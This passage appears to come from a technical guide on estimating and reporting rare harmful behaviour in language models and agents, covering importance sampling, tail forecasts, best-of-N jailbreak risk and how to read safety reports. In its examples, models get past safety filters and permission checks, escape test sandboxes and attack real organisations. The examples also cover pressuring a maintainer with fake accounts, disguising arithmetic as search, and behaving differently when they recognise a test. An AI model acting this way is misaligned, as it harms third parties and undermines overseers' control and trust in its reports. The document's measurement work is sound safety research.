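For common behaviour, weighted sampling may be no more precise than direct counting. Llama-3.1-8B answered one disinformation request harmfully 2.6% of the time. Estimates of that rate from 1,024 weighted samples had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, while direct counting with the same number of samples would have had a standard deviation of 0.50.

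Another advantage of weighted ensembles is that their samples can still give accurate estimates if the definition of harm changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that more stories counted as toxic, then reused their old samples. On one prompt, where the new rate was 2.9 in 10,000, reused samples from Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because the proposal had concentrated on stories that were toxic under the old definition. Weighted ensembles that used activations gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate.

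### When the prompt is random instead

This line of research began with Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which asks how often a randomly drawn input would make a model output a particular token under greedy decoding. Because the randomness is in the prompt, the answer is a rate over a stated distribution of inputs, not the per-scenario rate of a sampled model.

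Wu and Hilton tried importance sampling over inputs and a method that recombines activations. The recombination method splits each activation into two parts, which are assumed to be independent, and pairs parts from different inputs, so that 1,000 observed activations yield a million combinations. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest tokens and returns zero, while the recombination method tends to overestimate.

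Parulekar and Liu's alternative is *adaptive multilevel splitting*. It starts with many activations and scores each by how close the target token is to ranking first. It discards the lowest-scoring activations, copies the others, moves the copies slightly at random without letting their scores fall below a new level, and repeats. The scores determine each new level. The random moves follow a fitted approximation of the model's activations, so a poor fit biases the result.

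In their results, the best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalised relative to overestimates. When the two counted about equally, splitting was more accurate than the recombination method on models with one and four layers, and the two nearly tied on a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because its errors were usually overestimates. Squared relative error, a common measure, favours underestimates, which give false reassurance. An estimate of zero has a relative error of only 100%, while an estimate ten times too high has one of 900%, and squaring widens that gap.

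*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a system that needs only the tested model's text output. It uses a separate open model to turn lists of random numbers into prompts, sends them to the tested model, and scores the responses. It then applies splitting to the random numbers, moving towards prompts that produce more extreme responses. Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers. They tested ten open models on both behaviours and two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on long answers only. Some estimates took as few as 200 evaluations.

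The prompts come from an artificial distribution that depends on the helper model, so Eshra and colleagues describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

### What each method needs

Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, is importance sampling with a proposal produced automatically by training. The training makes the event more common while penalising departures from the original model, and the strength of the penalty depends on how uneven the importance weights have become. The method needs a training signal that steers the model towards the event, but no examples of the event. If the signal doesn't capture one kind of failure, the proposal may not cover it.

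Yang and colleagues could verify rates as low as one in a billion because most of their events were simple, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in an output of up to 50 tokens. For such events, a run is informative even if the token never appears, because the tester can add up the probabilities the model gave the token at each position before its first appearance. If the probability is 2 in 100 billion at each of 50 positions, the run contributes an estimate of one in a billion. Averaging these estimates over many runs gave a reference value with a relative standard error of 0.74% for the rarest GPT-2 events. A safety tester with access to token probabilities could do the same for any behaviour that depends on one recognisable token.

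On 60 GPT-2 events with rates between one in a billion and one in 10 million, the method used 128 samples per estimate after training on 38,400 runs. On average across the events, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. The training is wasteful for more common events. For one with a rate of 0.26%, the whole procedure took about 60 times as much computation as direct counting.

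| Method | What is random | What the tester needs | Accuracy or scale in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The answer | The model's parameters and a yes-or-no judge | Matched counting with 10–20 times fewer samples, down to about 1 in 10,000 |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | The answer | The model's parameters and a training signal | Within a factor of about 15 for rates of 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion |
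| Weighted ensembles (Liu and colleagues) | The answer | A way to continue partial answers and a graded score; activations help | About twice as efficient as counting near 1 in 100,000 |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | The prompt | Activations and a graded score | Beat an older method on two of three small models under symmetric scoring |
| RARETRAP (Eshra and colleagues) | The prompt | Text and a graded score | Gave estimates for 12 models, some from 200 evaluations |

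These accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, events and error measures differ.

### A common test with a billion responses

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on the same tasks. They sampled one billion responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, with 50 million for each of 20 prompts. They labelled every response for seven features that software can recognise, such as profanity, Chinese characters or a mention of goblins. Each of the benchmark's 21 tasks combines one prompt with one feature, and the feature appears in about one in 100,000 to one in ten responses, depending on the task.

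Each method builds a sampler that should show the feature in at least 10% of its outputs. Xun and colleagues then measure how closely those outputs match the original model's own examples. One measure is the *forward KL divergence*, D, which is high when the sampler rarely produces examples that are common under the original model. It also indicates how many samples an accurate estimate of the rate needs:

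samples needed ≈ exp(D) / (share of outputs with the feature)

No method was faithful and also needed few uses of the model. Methods that only write special instructions or adjust activations stopped improving after about 100,000 uses. Training on genuine examples continued to improve but needed about a million uses to match them, mostly because finding the examples required ordinary sampling. None of the more elaborate training methods from earlier research was clearly better than this simple approach.

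In one task, the model used profanity in 5.6 of every 100,000 answers to a question about a phrase. A low-compute sampler that used a selected instruction had a D of 25.1, so an accurate estimate would need at least 80 billion samples. The trained sampler had a D of 3.1 and would need at most a few hundred samples, but building it required running the model 3.7 million times. Sampling 3.7 million ordinary answers would produce about 200 with profanity, enough to estimate the rate to within about 7% by counting.

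Across the benchmark, when Xun and colleagues estimated rates from 960 samples per sampler, the best low-compute methods were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90. The trained samplers were wrong by a factor of about four at their largest training budget. Most of the large errors were underestimates. On these tasks, using that budget for direct counting instead would have been more accurate, even at a rate of one in 100,000. The low-compute methods are more defensible, because a tester limited to 20,000 runs would probably see no failures at that rate, and a very rough estimate may be better than none.

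These results seem less favourable than those of Angell and colleagues, whose approach to building samplers is in the benchmark. That approach met the 10% requirement on 12 of the 21 tasks. Success depended more on the feature than on its rarity. On a wider set of tasks, the approach always passed for profanity and always failed for mentions of goblins. The requirement is also stricter than estimation needs, since raising a rate from one in 100,000 to 1% could save many samples. Blending a sampler with the original model, as Angell and colleagues do, improved the match for every method that Xun and colleagues tried it on.

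Probabilities may be harder to estimate for safety behaviours than for text patterns. Xun and colleagues also tested two behaviours that need a model as judge, encouraging suicide and claiming to have a human body, in answers of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse on these than on the main benchmark, although both behaviours occurred more than once in 5,000 answers.

### Why agents are harder

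An agent's run can contain tens of thousands of tokens, and importance weights multiply across all of them. If the original model gives each of 20,000 tokens a probability just 0.1% higher than the proposal does, the weight is about 480 million. Tool results don't affect the weight if the environment responds to both models in the same way, because their probabilities cancel. Angell and colleagues give a formula for multi-turn conversations, but they tested only single answers from models without separate reasoning.

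Splitting avoids these weights, but the tester must be able to copy a run partway through. Copying the transcript isn't enough if the agent has changed files or sent messages. A tester can save and restore a simulated computer, but not a live website or a person who has already read an email.

Many harmful actions also lack a graded score. An agent either deleted the database or it didn't, and most harmless runs don't show how close they came. The ideal score would be the chance that a partial run ends in failure, but Yang and colleagues point out that before the first token, this chance is the rate the tester wants to estimate. They suggest guiding the search with a necessary condition instead, such as issuing a delete command, and letting the judge decide afterwards whether the full event occurred. This works only if the condition covers every important route to the harm.

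Outside testers of commercial models usually can't see the probability of every sampled token, including those in hidden reasoning, so they can't calculate importance weights for a complete run. They can use weighted ensembles only if the service lets them continue a partial answer exactly where it stopped. Developers have both kinds of access to their own models, so they are in a much better position to use these methods.

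### Milestones for agent tasks

A simpler approach for agents is to divide a task into milestones and multiply their success rates. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) used it in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* to estimate small chances that an agent would complete a difficult task. If the agent fails a milestone, the tester puts it in a state where that milestone is complete and lets it attempt the next one. With four milestones and a 10% success rate on each, the estimate is one in 10,000, even though nobody has seen the agent complete the whole task.

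The milestone method starts each stage from a state that someone else prepared, whereas splitting continues from states the agent reached itself, in the proportions in which it reached them. The milestone method's product of stage probabilities is therefore correct only if the agent would do as well from the prepared states as from those it reaches itself.

This assumption can fail badly. Suppose an agent begins with a sound plan in 10% of runs, then passes each of four milestones 80% of the time. With a poor plan, it passes each one 5% of the time. Its true overall success rate is about 4.1%, almost all of it from runs with a sound plan. If the agent has to make a new plan at each milestone, its success rate on each is 12.5%, and multiplying the four rates gives only 0.024%. This estimate is about 170 times too low because it counts the chance of choosing a sound plan four times instead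 of once. The estimate can also be too high, for instance if an expert's prepared files are easier to work with than the agent's own.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested the method against agents' actual success rates. The method reduced the variance of the estimates but underestimated success on many realistic tasks. An agent may also solve a task without reaching the chosen milestones.

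They found a larger underestimate in a second method from Phuong and colleagues, in which an expert picks the best of several actions that the agent proposes at each step. The calculation then lowers the success rate to account for the expert's help. If the expert picks one of ten actions, counting this as a one-in-ten chance implies that the other nine would have failed. If five of the ten would have worked, the true chance at that step was one in two.

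Starting from a prepared state can also distort estimates of harmful behaviour. An agent that finds its monitoring already switched off may act differently from one that switched it off itself, and it may recognise that it is being tested. Testers could avoid this by restarting from saved states of the agent's own runs, but only if they can copy the environment.

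## Forecasting from a test to the scale of deployment

A developer who has measured the rate on each of 1,000 test queries still has to estimate what will happen when people send millions. The average rate in the test is a poor guide if a few queries account for most of the risk, because a small test may contain none of them.

Suppose one query in 10,000 makes a model misbehave half the time, and each of the rest does so once in a million runs. The true average rate is about 51 in a million. A test of 1,000 random queries has a 90% chance of missing all the risky ones, in which case it would give an average of one in a million, even if the tester measured every rate perfectly. Based on that average, the developer would expect 0.1 failures over 100,000 user queries, but would get about five.

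### Worst query, share above a threshold, aggregate risk

Jones and colleagues describe the risk from n queries with three quantities. The *worst-query risk* is the highest per-scenario rate among the queries. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose rate exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when each query runs once.

In the example, 100,000 queries almost certainly include a risky one, so the worst-query risk is 50%. One query in 10,000 has a risk above a 10% threshold. The aggregate risk is about 99.4%.

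When queries arrive at random and each runs once, aggregate risk depends only on the true average failure rate. A second model with a 51-in-a-million chance of failing on every query would therefore have the same risk. As with models A and B earlier, the two differ in what an attacker can gain by repeating a query.

### The Gumbel-tail forecast

Jones and colleagues forecast all three quantities by assuming that the highest rates in a test rise with the number of queries in a regular way. They first turn each query's rate p into a score:

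ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A rate of one in a million has a score of −2.63, a rate of 1% has −1.53, and a rate of 50% has 0.37. The score can take any value, so extending a trend in it never produces a probability above 100%.

Next, they rank the test queries by score. In a test of 1,000, one query in 1,000 scores at least as high as the top query, and one in 100 scores at least as high as the tenth. This share is the survival function, S. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line by least squares:

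ln S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast for n queries, they look for the score Q that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

ln(1/n) = aQ + b

and, because ln(1/n) is −ln n,

Q = −(ln n + b) / a

The paper prints this last line with ln n − b, which does not follow from the previous line. The final step converts the score back to a rate with p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

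Here is an example with invented numbers. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest rate is 1%, the tenth-highest is 0.01%, and the eight between them lie on the line that joins these two. The scores of these two queries are −1.527 and −2.220, and their values of ln S are −6.908 and −4.605. The slope is therefore −2.303/0.693 = −3.32, and b is −11.98. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.51, so Q is −0.14 and the forecast rate is 32%.

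| Number of queries | Score that one query exceeds | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (observed) | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −0.83 | 10% |
| 100,000 | −0.14 | 32% |
| 1 million | 0.55 | 56% |

With the printed sign, the formula would give a rate of 99.7% for 1,000 queries, where the test found 1%.

The same line gives the other two quantities. A rate of 50% corresponds to a score of 0.37, and about one query in 540,000 scores higher. To estimate the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing queries at random. They use observed rates within the range of the test and the fitted line beyond it. If the line in the example describes all queries, the average rate is about 0.0057%, and roughly four fifths of that comes from the riskiest 0.1% of queries.

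The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three families. One is the Gumbel distribution, also used for the noise in the account of sampling above, and its log survival function is almost straight at high values. Jones and colleagues expect this family partly by analogy with training, in which a model's error falls as a power law in the amount of optimisation. Searching through more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so the assumption is plausible, but it still needs to be tested.

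### How well it forecast

For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues split these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated deployment. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For comparison, they also used a log-normal method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set, so ordinary queries affected its forecast as much as risky ones.

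They measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (a factor of 47) | 2.4 (a factor of 235) |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 (a factor of 6) | 3.7 (a factor of 4,500) |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 (a factor of 19) | 2.5 (a factor of 330) |

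The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, yet 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were typically wrong by a factor of more than 2,000. Many of these misses probably involved rates too small to matter, since the average gap between the forecast and actual rates was below two percentage points in every setting.

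In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, rather than the rate of harmful answers. They could calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities in a single pass, which takes little compute, but it leaves out answers that give the same information in different words. To estimate the share of queries above a threshold, they used the probability of a key word, given the start of the sentence. This gives higher values, but they apply to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer.

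In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted how many contained the key word. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 when the highest rate in the test set was used as the forecast. When no test query reached a rate of 50% but some deployment query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. These results are more relevant to safety than the main ones, although the extrapolation was shorter and the rates were much higher.

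Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and looked for prompts that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. On single questions, the Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average and the log-normal ones by 12. When they combined answers to ten questions, the log-normal method did slightly better, with an average error of 5.6 points against 7.3, so fitting only the tail isn't always more accurate. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does as an agent.

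### What ten points can support

Even if the straight line is correct, ten points determine its slope only to within about 30%. In the worked example, a slope error of that size would move the forecast for 100,000 queries from 32% to between about 17% and 47%. In practice, much of the error comes from which queries happen to be in the test set. When Jones and colleagues averaged forecasts over many random test sets, the error in the share of queries above a threshold fell from a factor of about 6 to about 2.4. A developer with only one test set can't average this way, but can check how much the forecast changes when the ten points come from different parts of the set.

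The highest measured rates are also partly luck, as with the worst scenario in a test, and the line carries that error into the forecast. If all 1,000 test queries had a true rate of 1% and the tester ran each 100 times, the ten highest measured rates would mostly be 4% or 5%, and a line through them would forecast still higher rates in deployment. More runs on the queries with the highest measured rates reduce this error, and the importance sampling described earlier can too. Queries with no failures have no usable score, so the method also needs at least ten queries on which the behaviour occurred.

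The points may also come from a part of the curve that doesn't predict the tail. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the log survival function would bend downwards, and a straight line would overshoot more the further it went. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts tend to be too high, by more the further they extrapolate, which is consistent with such a bend. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous. In the example that opened this section, 1,000 sampled queries would probably all have a rate of one in a million, and no line through their scores could predict the one query in 10,000 with a rate of 50%.

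Estimating the shape of the tail from the data, instead of assuming it, is difficult. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) studies the severity of different answers to one prompt and proposes a protocol for catching false positives in such estimates. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model so that a forecast from a small set of tasks matches the model's worst case. According to the paper, ordinary safety training can lower every risk score by the same factor without changing the tail's shape, so a forecast that was too low before training may still be too low afterwards.

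Rough forecasts can still help testers decide where to look. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between two models for writing attacks, a cheap one and a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. Choosing by forecast gave the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always using the model that was more often the right choice. When the choice changed the result by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

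### Forecasting without a curve

Angell and colleagues forecast risk on unseen queries without assuming a tail shape. If F is the share of test queries with a rate at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

1 − Fⁿ

For example, if one test query in 1,000 is above the threshold, 1,000 new queries have a 63% chance of including another.

Angell and colleagues tested this on the rewordings described earlier, 25 for each of 309 harmful requests. They put a random 30% in the test set and treated the rest as the deployment. The forecasts were close to the results there. But the chance that none of a request's 25 rewordings landed in the test set was about 0.01%, so nearly every deployment query was a rewording of something in the test. The formula also gives zero for any threshold that no test query exceeds, however large n is, so it can't forecast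 a query worse than the worst one already seen.

The most harmful rewordings also produced a harmful answer in far fewer samples. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues compared the original wording with the rewording that had the highest estimated rate of harmful answers. With 100 samples per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

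### Repeated attempts at the same request

An attacker with a fixed goal may try the same request thousands of times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how often such an attacker succeeds. They assume that each harmful request has its own success rate per attempt, and that these rates follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, as in the hierarchical models above. The chance of at least one success in N attempts at a randomly chosen request is then

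1 − [Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N this is close to

1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The share of requests that have resisted every attempt therefore shrinks as a power of N, and α sets the speed. A small α means that many requests have rates near zero, so the share shrinks slowly. (In one passage, Feng and colleagues describe this the wrong way round.)

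Their preferred version, part of a method they call SABER, starts from the share of requests broken in n attempts and needs only α:

share broken in N = 1 − (1 − share broken in n) × (n/N)^α

If 60% of requests break within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the share still unbroken after 1,000 attempts is 40% × 0.1^0.3, or about 20%. The forecast is therefore that about 80% of requests will break within 1,000 attempts.

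Feng and colleagues tried this on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the share that would be broken within 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points. It put each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − rate)^1000, so it predicted that any request not broken in the first 100 attempts never would be. But a request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of not being broken in 100 attempts, and a less than 1% chance of not being broken in 1,000.

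In one case, the attack randomly changed letters and capitalization in requests to GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model. It succeeded on 92.6% of the requests within 1,000 attempts, compared with predictions of 89.4% from SABER and 77.2% from the simpler method. The attack was less successful than a trained attack model on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so ranking attacks by single attempts can give the wrong order for a persistent attacker.

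The average error makes SABER look slightly more accurate than it is, because several of the 12 combinations were already close to 100%. Its largest error was 6 points, and the forecasts covered only a tenfold increase. The formula predicts that every request will eventually succeed at much larger N, which will be wrong if a filter blocks some of them every time. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted parameters describe one set of requests, one attack method and one judge, and may change if any of these changes.

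An "attempt" here usually includes a newly altered prompt, so the rate applies to a request combined with an attack method, and is not a per-scenario rate for one fixed wording. Repeating one query and trying new ones carry different risks. Suppose half of all queries each work 2% of the time and the other half never work. An attacker who picks one query at random and repeats it 100 times succeeds 43% of the time, because half the time the query is useless. An attacker who tries 100 different queries succeeds 63% of the time. Trying new queries is always at least as good for an attacker who doesn't know which ones work, but an attacker who has found a good query does better to keep repeating it.

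### Forecasts checked against real use

All of these methods treat the test queries as a fair sample of what will come later. Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment queries from the same distribution and did not study what happens when the distributions differ. The largest published check on that assumption comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer from each, and had a new model write a replacement. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replacements, then counted the same kinds in real conversations with the new model after its release.

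OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across GPT-5.4 and two earlier models. OpenAI registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before looking at the results.

The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Overall, the forecasts did not beat the much simpler guess that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. They were closer than that guess for 11 of the 20 behaviours. They did better on the behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5,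 where prediction was most useful, and were closer for 8 of those 11.

To test whether the errors came from changes in what users asked, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. Any remaining gap from the real rates had to come from differences between the simulation and the live service, and these differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Over the few months between two releases, changes in what people asked therefore mattered less than getting the configuration right.

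Older conversations make worse forecasts. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT data. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for six behaviours tied to agents and tool use, which WildChat hardly covers, than for the rest. A developer releasing a model with new abilities faces a similar gap, because no past conversations show how people will use those abilities.

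OpenAI checks whether a test resembles deployment but doesn't extrapolate to rarer events. It says its simulation cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which is importance sampling applied to prompts. The Gumbel-tail method could start from the same conversations, but Jones and colleagues checked it only against simulated deployments, so its accuracy for millions of real users is unknown.

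### Models that recognise tests, and attackers who learn

Real conversations also help with models that behave differently when they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, but 99 to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests. Extrapolation can't correct for a model that behaves better in tests, because all its data come from tests. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and should be read alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

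Attackers break the assumption in another way, because they learn from the model's answers and share what works. In the worked example, one query in 100,000 has a rate of 32% or more, and the average rate is 0.0057%. If someone posts such a query online and it grows to one in every 1,000 queries the model receives, it adds at least 0.032 percentage points to the average rate, which rises more than sixfold even though the model hasn't changed. The original forecast may still have been right for the queries it covered.

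For this reason, Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release. A developer can estimate the highest rates among incoming queries, refit the line as more arrive, and predict how soon the worst query is likely to cross a chosen threshold. This catches a gradual change in use, but a newly shared jailbreak may spread before the next estimate.

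## How to report rare harmful behaviour

Some published safety reports describe a rare behaviour only with a word such as "rarely", while others give a count, the number of runs and enough detail for someone else to repeat the measurement.

### What developers and institutes publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports monitoring of the company's internal use. Its executive summary mentions "rare cases" of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and "very rare cases" of it starting helper agents with permission checks switched off. These occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions".

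An upper bound such as "below 0.01% of completions" is more useful than a word like "rarely", but the summary doesn't give the number of cases or completions. One million completions could have included almost 100 cases, and 100 million almost 10,000. The unit also matters, because a completion is one model output and an agent's run contains many. If each run had 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that 2% of runs contained a case.

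Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that it was less inclined to break out of closed test environments. To judge such a comparison, a reader needs both models' rates and the number of runs behind each. According to the new system card, recognising a test appeared to influence a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) finds the card's wording confusing and objects that the card hardly estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the audit underestimates its rate of harmful behaviour.

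The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports small counts openly. In one of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from edited summaries of that run, with simulated tools. One summary included 16 edits suggesting that the maintainer was a real outsider, plus a section headed DO NOT ATTACK. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, from which a reader can calculate an exact 95% interval of 2.5% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues also explain that they left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often, and they label some printed excerpts as cherry-picked.

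Xun and colleagues give the most complete description of their sampling, though for an easier problem. For their billion sampled answers, they state the temperature (1), top-p (1), the length limit (50 tokens) and that reasoning was off. They kept only combinations of prompt and behaviour with at least 500 occurrences, which holds the relative standard error below 5%. They also released every answer with its labels, so anyone who prefers a different definition can recount. Safety testers can report their settings just as fully, even though they can't collect 50 million agent runs per scenario.

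| Publication | Result | Out of | Source of the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card | Fewer than 0.01% | Monitored completions | The company's internal use |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | 3 | 25 continuations of one edited run | A real incident |
| OpenAI's deployment study, for "calculator hacking" | 35.2 | 100,000 answers | Real ChatGPT conversations |
| Xun and colleagues, for profanity on one prompt | 5.6 | 100,000 answers, from a sample of 50 million | Random prompts from a public chat collection |

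Research papers have similar gaps. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers on agents often report a single success rate from one run per task and too rarely state how many runs they used.

### The "one in 47,000" figure

In July 2026, Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents among 141,006 runs. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

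Live in the Future's *141,006 Test Sessions. 3 Escaped Agents* (2026) divided the two numbers in its title and presented the result, one in 47,002, as a containment failure rate. It projected about 777 escapes a year from 100,000 agent sessions a day, but warned that ordinary work should be safer than hacking exercises.

The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs attacked the same company. The rate per run is therefore 6 in 141,006, or one in 23,501, rather than the 3 in 141,006 obtained by dividing incidents by runs. If the runs were independent, the exact 95% interval would be about one in 64,000 to one in 10,800. The true uncertainty is larger because four of the six runs came from the same scenario and so were not independent.

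In a September follow-up, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. This raised the count to seven runs, but the seventh was not among the original 141,006. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe.

| Count | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,002 |
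| 6 runs | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,501 |
| 7 runs | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |

None of these fractions measures how often Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many runs had a working connection and gave the model some reason to use it. Anthropic says only that Claude could have obtained internet access in the 141,006 runs.

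AISI's test shows how much the denominator matters. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21% (exact 95% interval 10% to 36%, if the runs were independent), about 5,000 times the rate of one in 23,501. The two figures also cover different models and tasks. In both cases the testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its released products, so neither figure applies to ordinary use.

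These incidents also show the danger of drawing conclusions from a single run. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model, an internal research version, had stopped attacking once it realised its target was real. When the company later restarted that run from intermediate points, the model kept attacking in most continuations. Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been luck.

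### What a report should contain

A harm rate depends on how the model was tested as well as on the model itself, so a report has to describe the test conditions. Kaur lists the method used to elicit the behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat the testers have in mind and the sampling settings.

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Numbers of failures and runs, and what counts as a run | A percentage alone hides how little evidence there may be |
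| Interval, confidence level and method | Common methods disagree near zero |
| Model version, system prompt, tools, scaffold, sampler settings, limits and safeguards | Each can change the rate |
| How the testers chose the scenarios | A random sample supports an average, while a search for failures does not |
| Failures and runs for each scenario | Two models with the same average can carry very different risks |
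| Chance of at least one failure in a stated number of tries | Users and attackers can retry |
| The judge's error rates, and how many runs people read | False alarms can outnumber real failures |
| Severity, with attempts separate from completed harm | Failures at the same rate can differ greatly in consequences |
| The kind and volume of use behind any forecast | A rate from one kind of task may not apply to another |
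| The planned number of runs, the stopping rule and any exclusions | Stopping early or dropping runs can bias the rate |

A useful report would separate what the model tried to do, what it succeeded in doing and what damage followed, because one word can't describe severity adequately. AISI (2026), for example, calls its July incident serious although it caused no real-world harm. An attack may fail only because someone intervened.

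Judge errors matter even when the aim is only to compare models. In its follow-up, Anthropic used language models to classify outputs and could not check every classification by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because comparisons depend less on how strict the judge is. But comparisons are less reliable for rare behaviour. The judge from the earlier example catches 90% of failures but also flags 1% of harmless runs, so true rates of 0.1% and 0.2% appear as 1.09% and 1.18%, and a doubling looks like an 8% increase.

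### Clean results and failures found by searching

When evaluators observe no harmful behaviour, they should report the number of runs and an upper limit on the rate, because 10 clean runs rule out far less than 10,000. For example, instead of "we saw no sabotage", they could write "we saw no sabotage in 500 runs, which puts the average rate on these scenarios below 0.6% at 95% confidence".

This assumes that the judge would have noticed every case. If it catches only a share s of them, the limit after n clean runs rises to about

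3 / (n × s)

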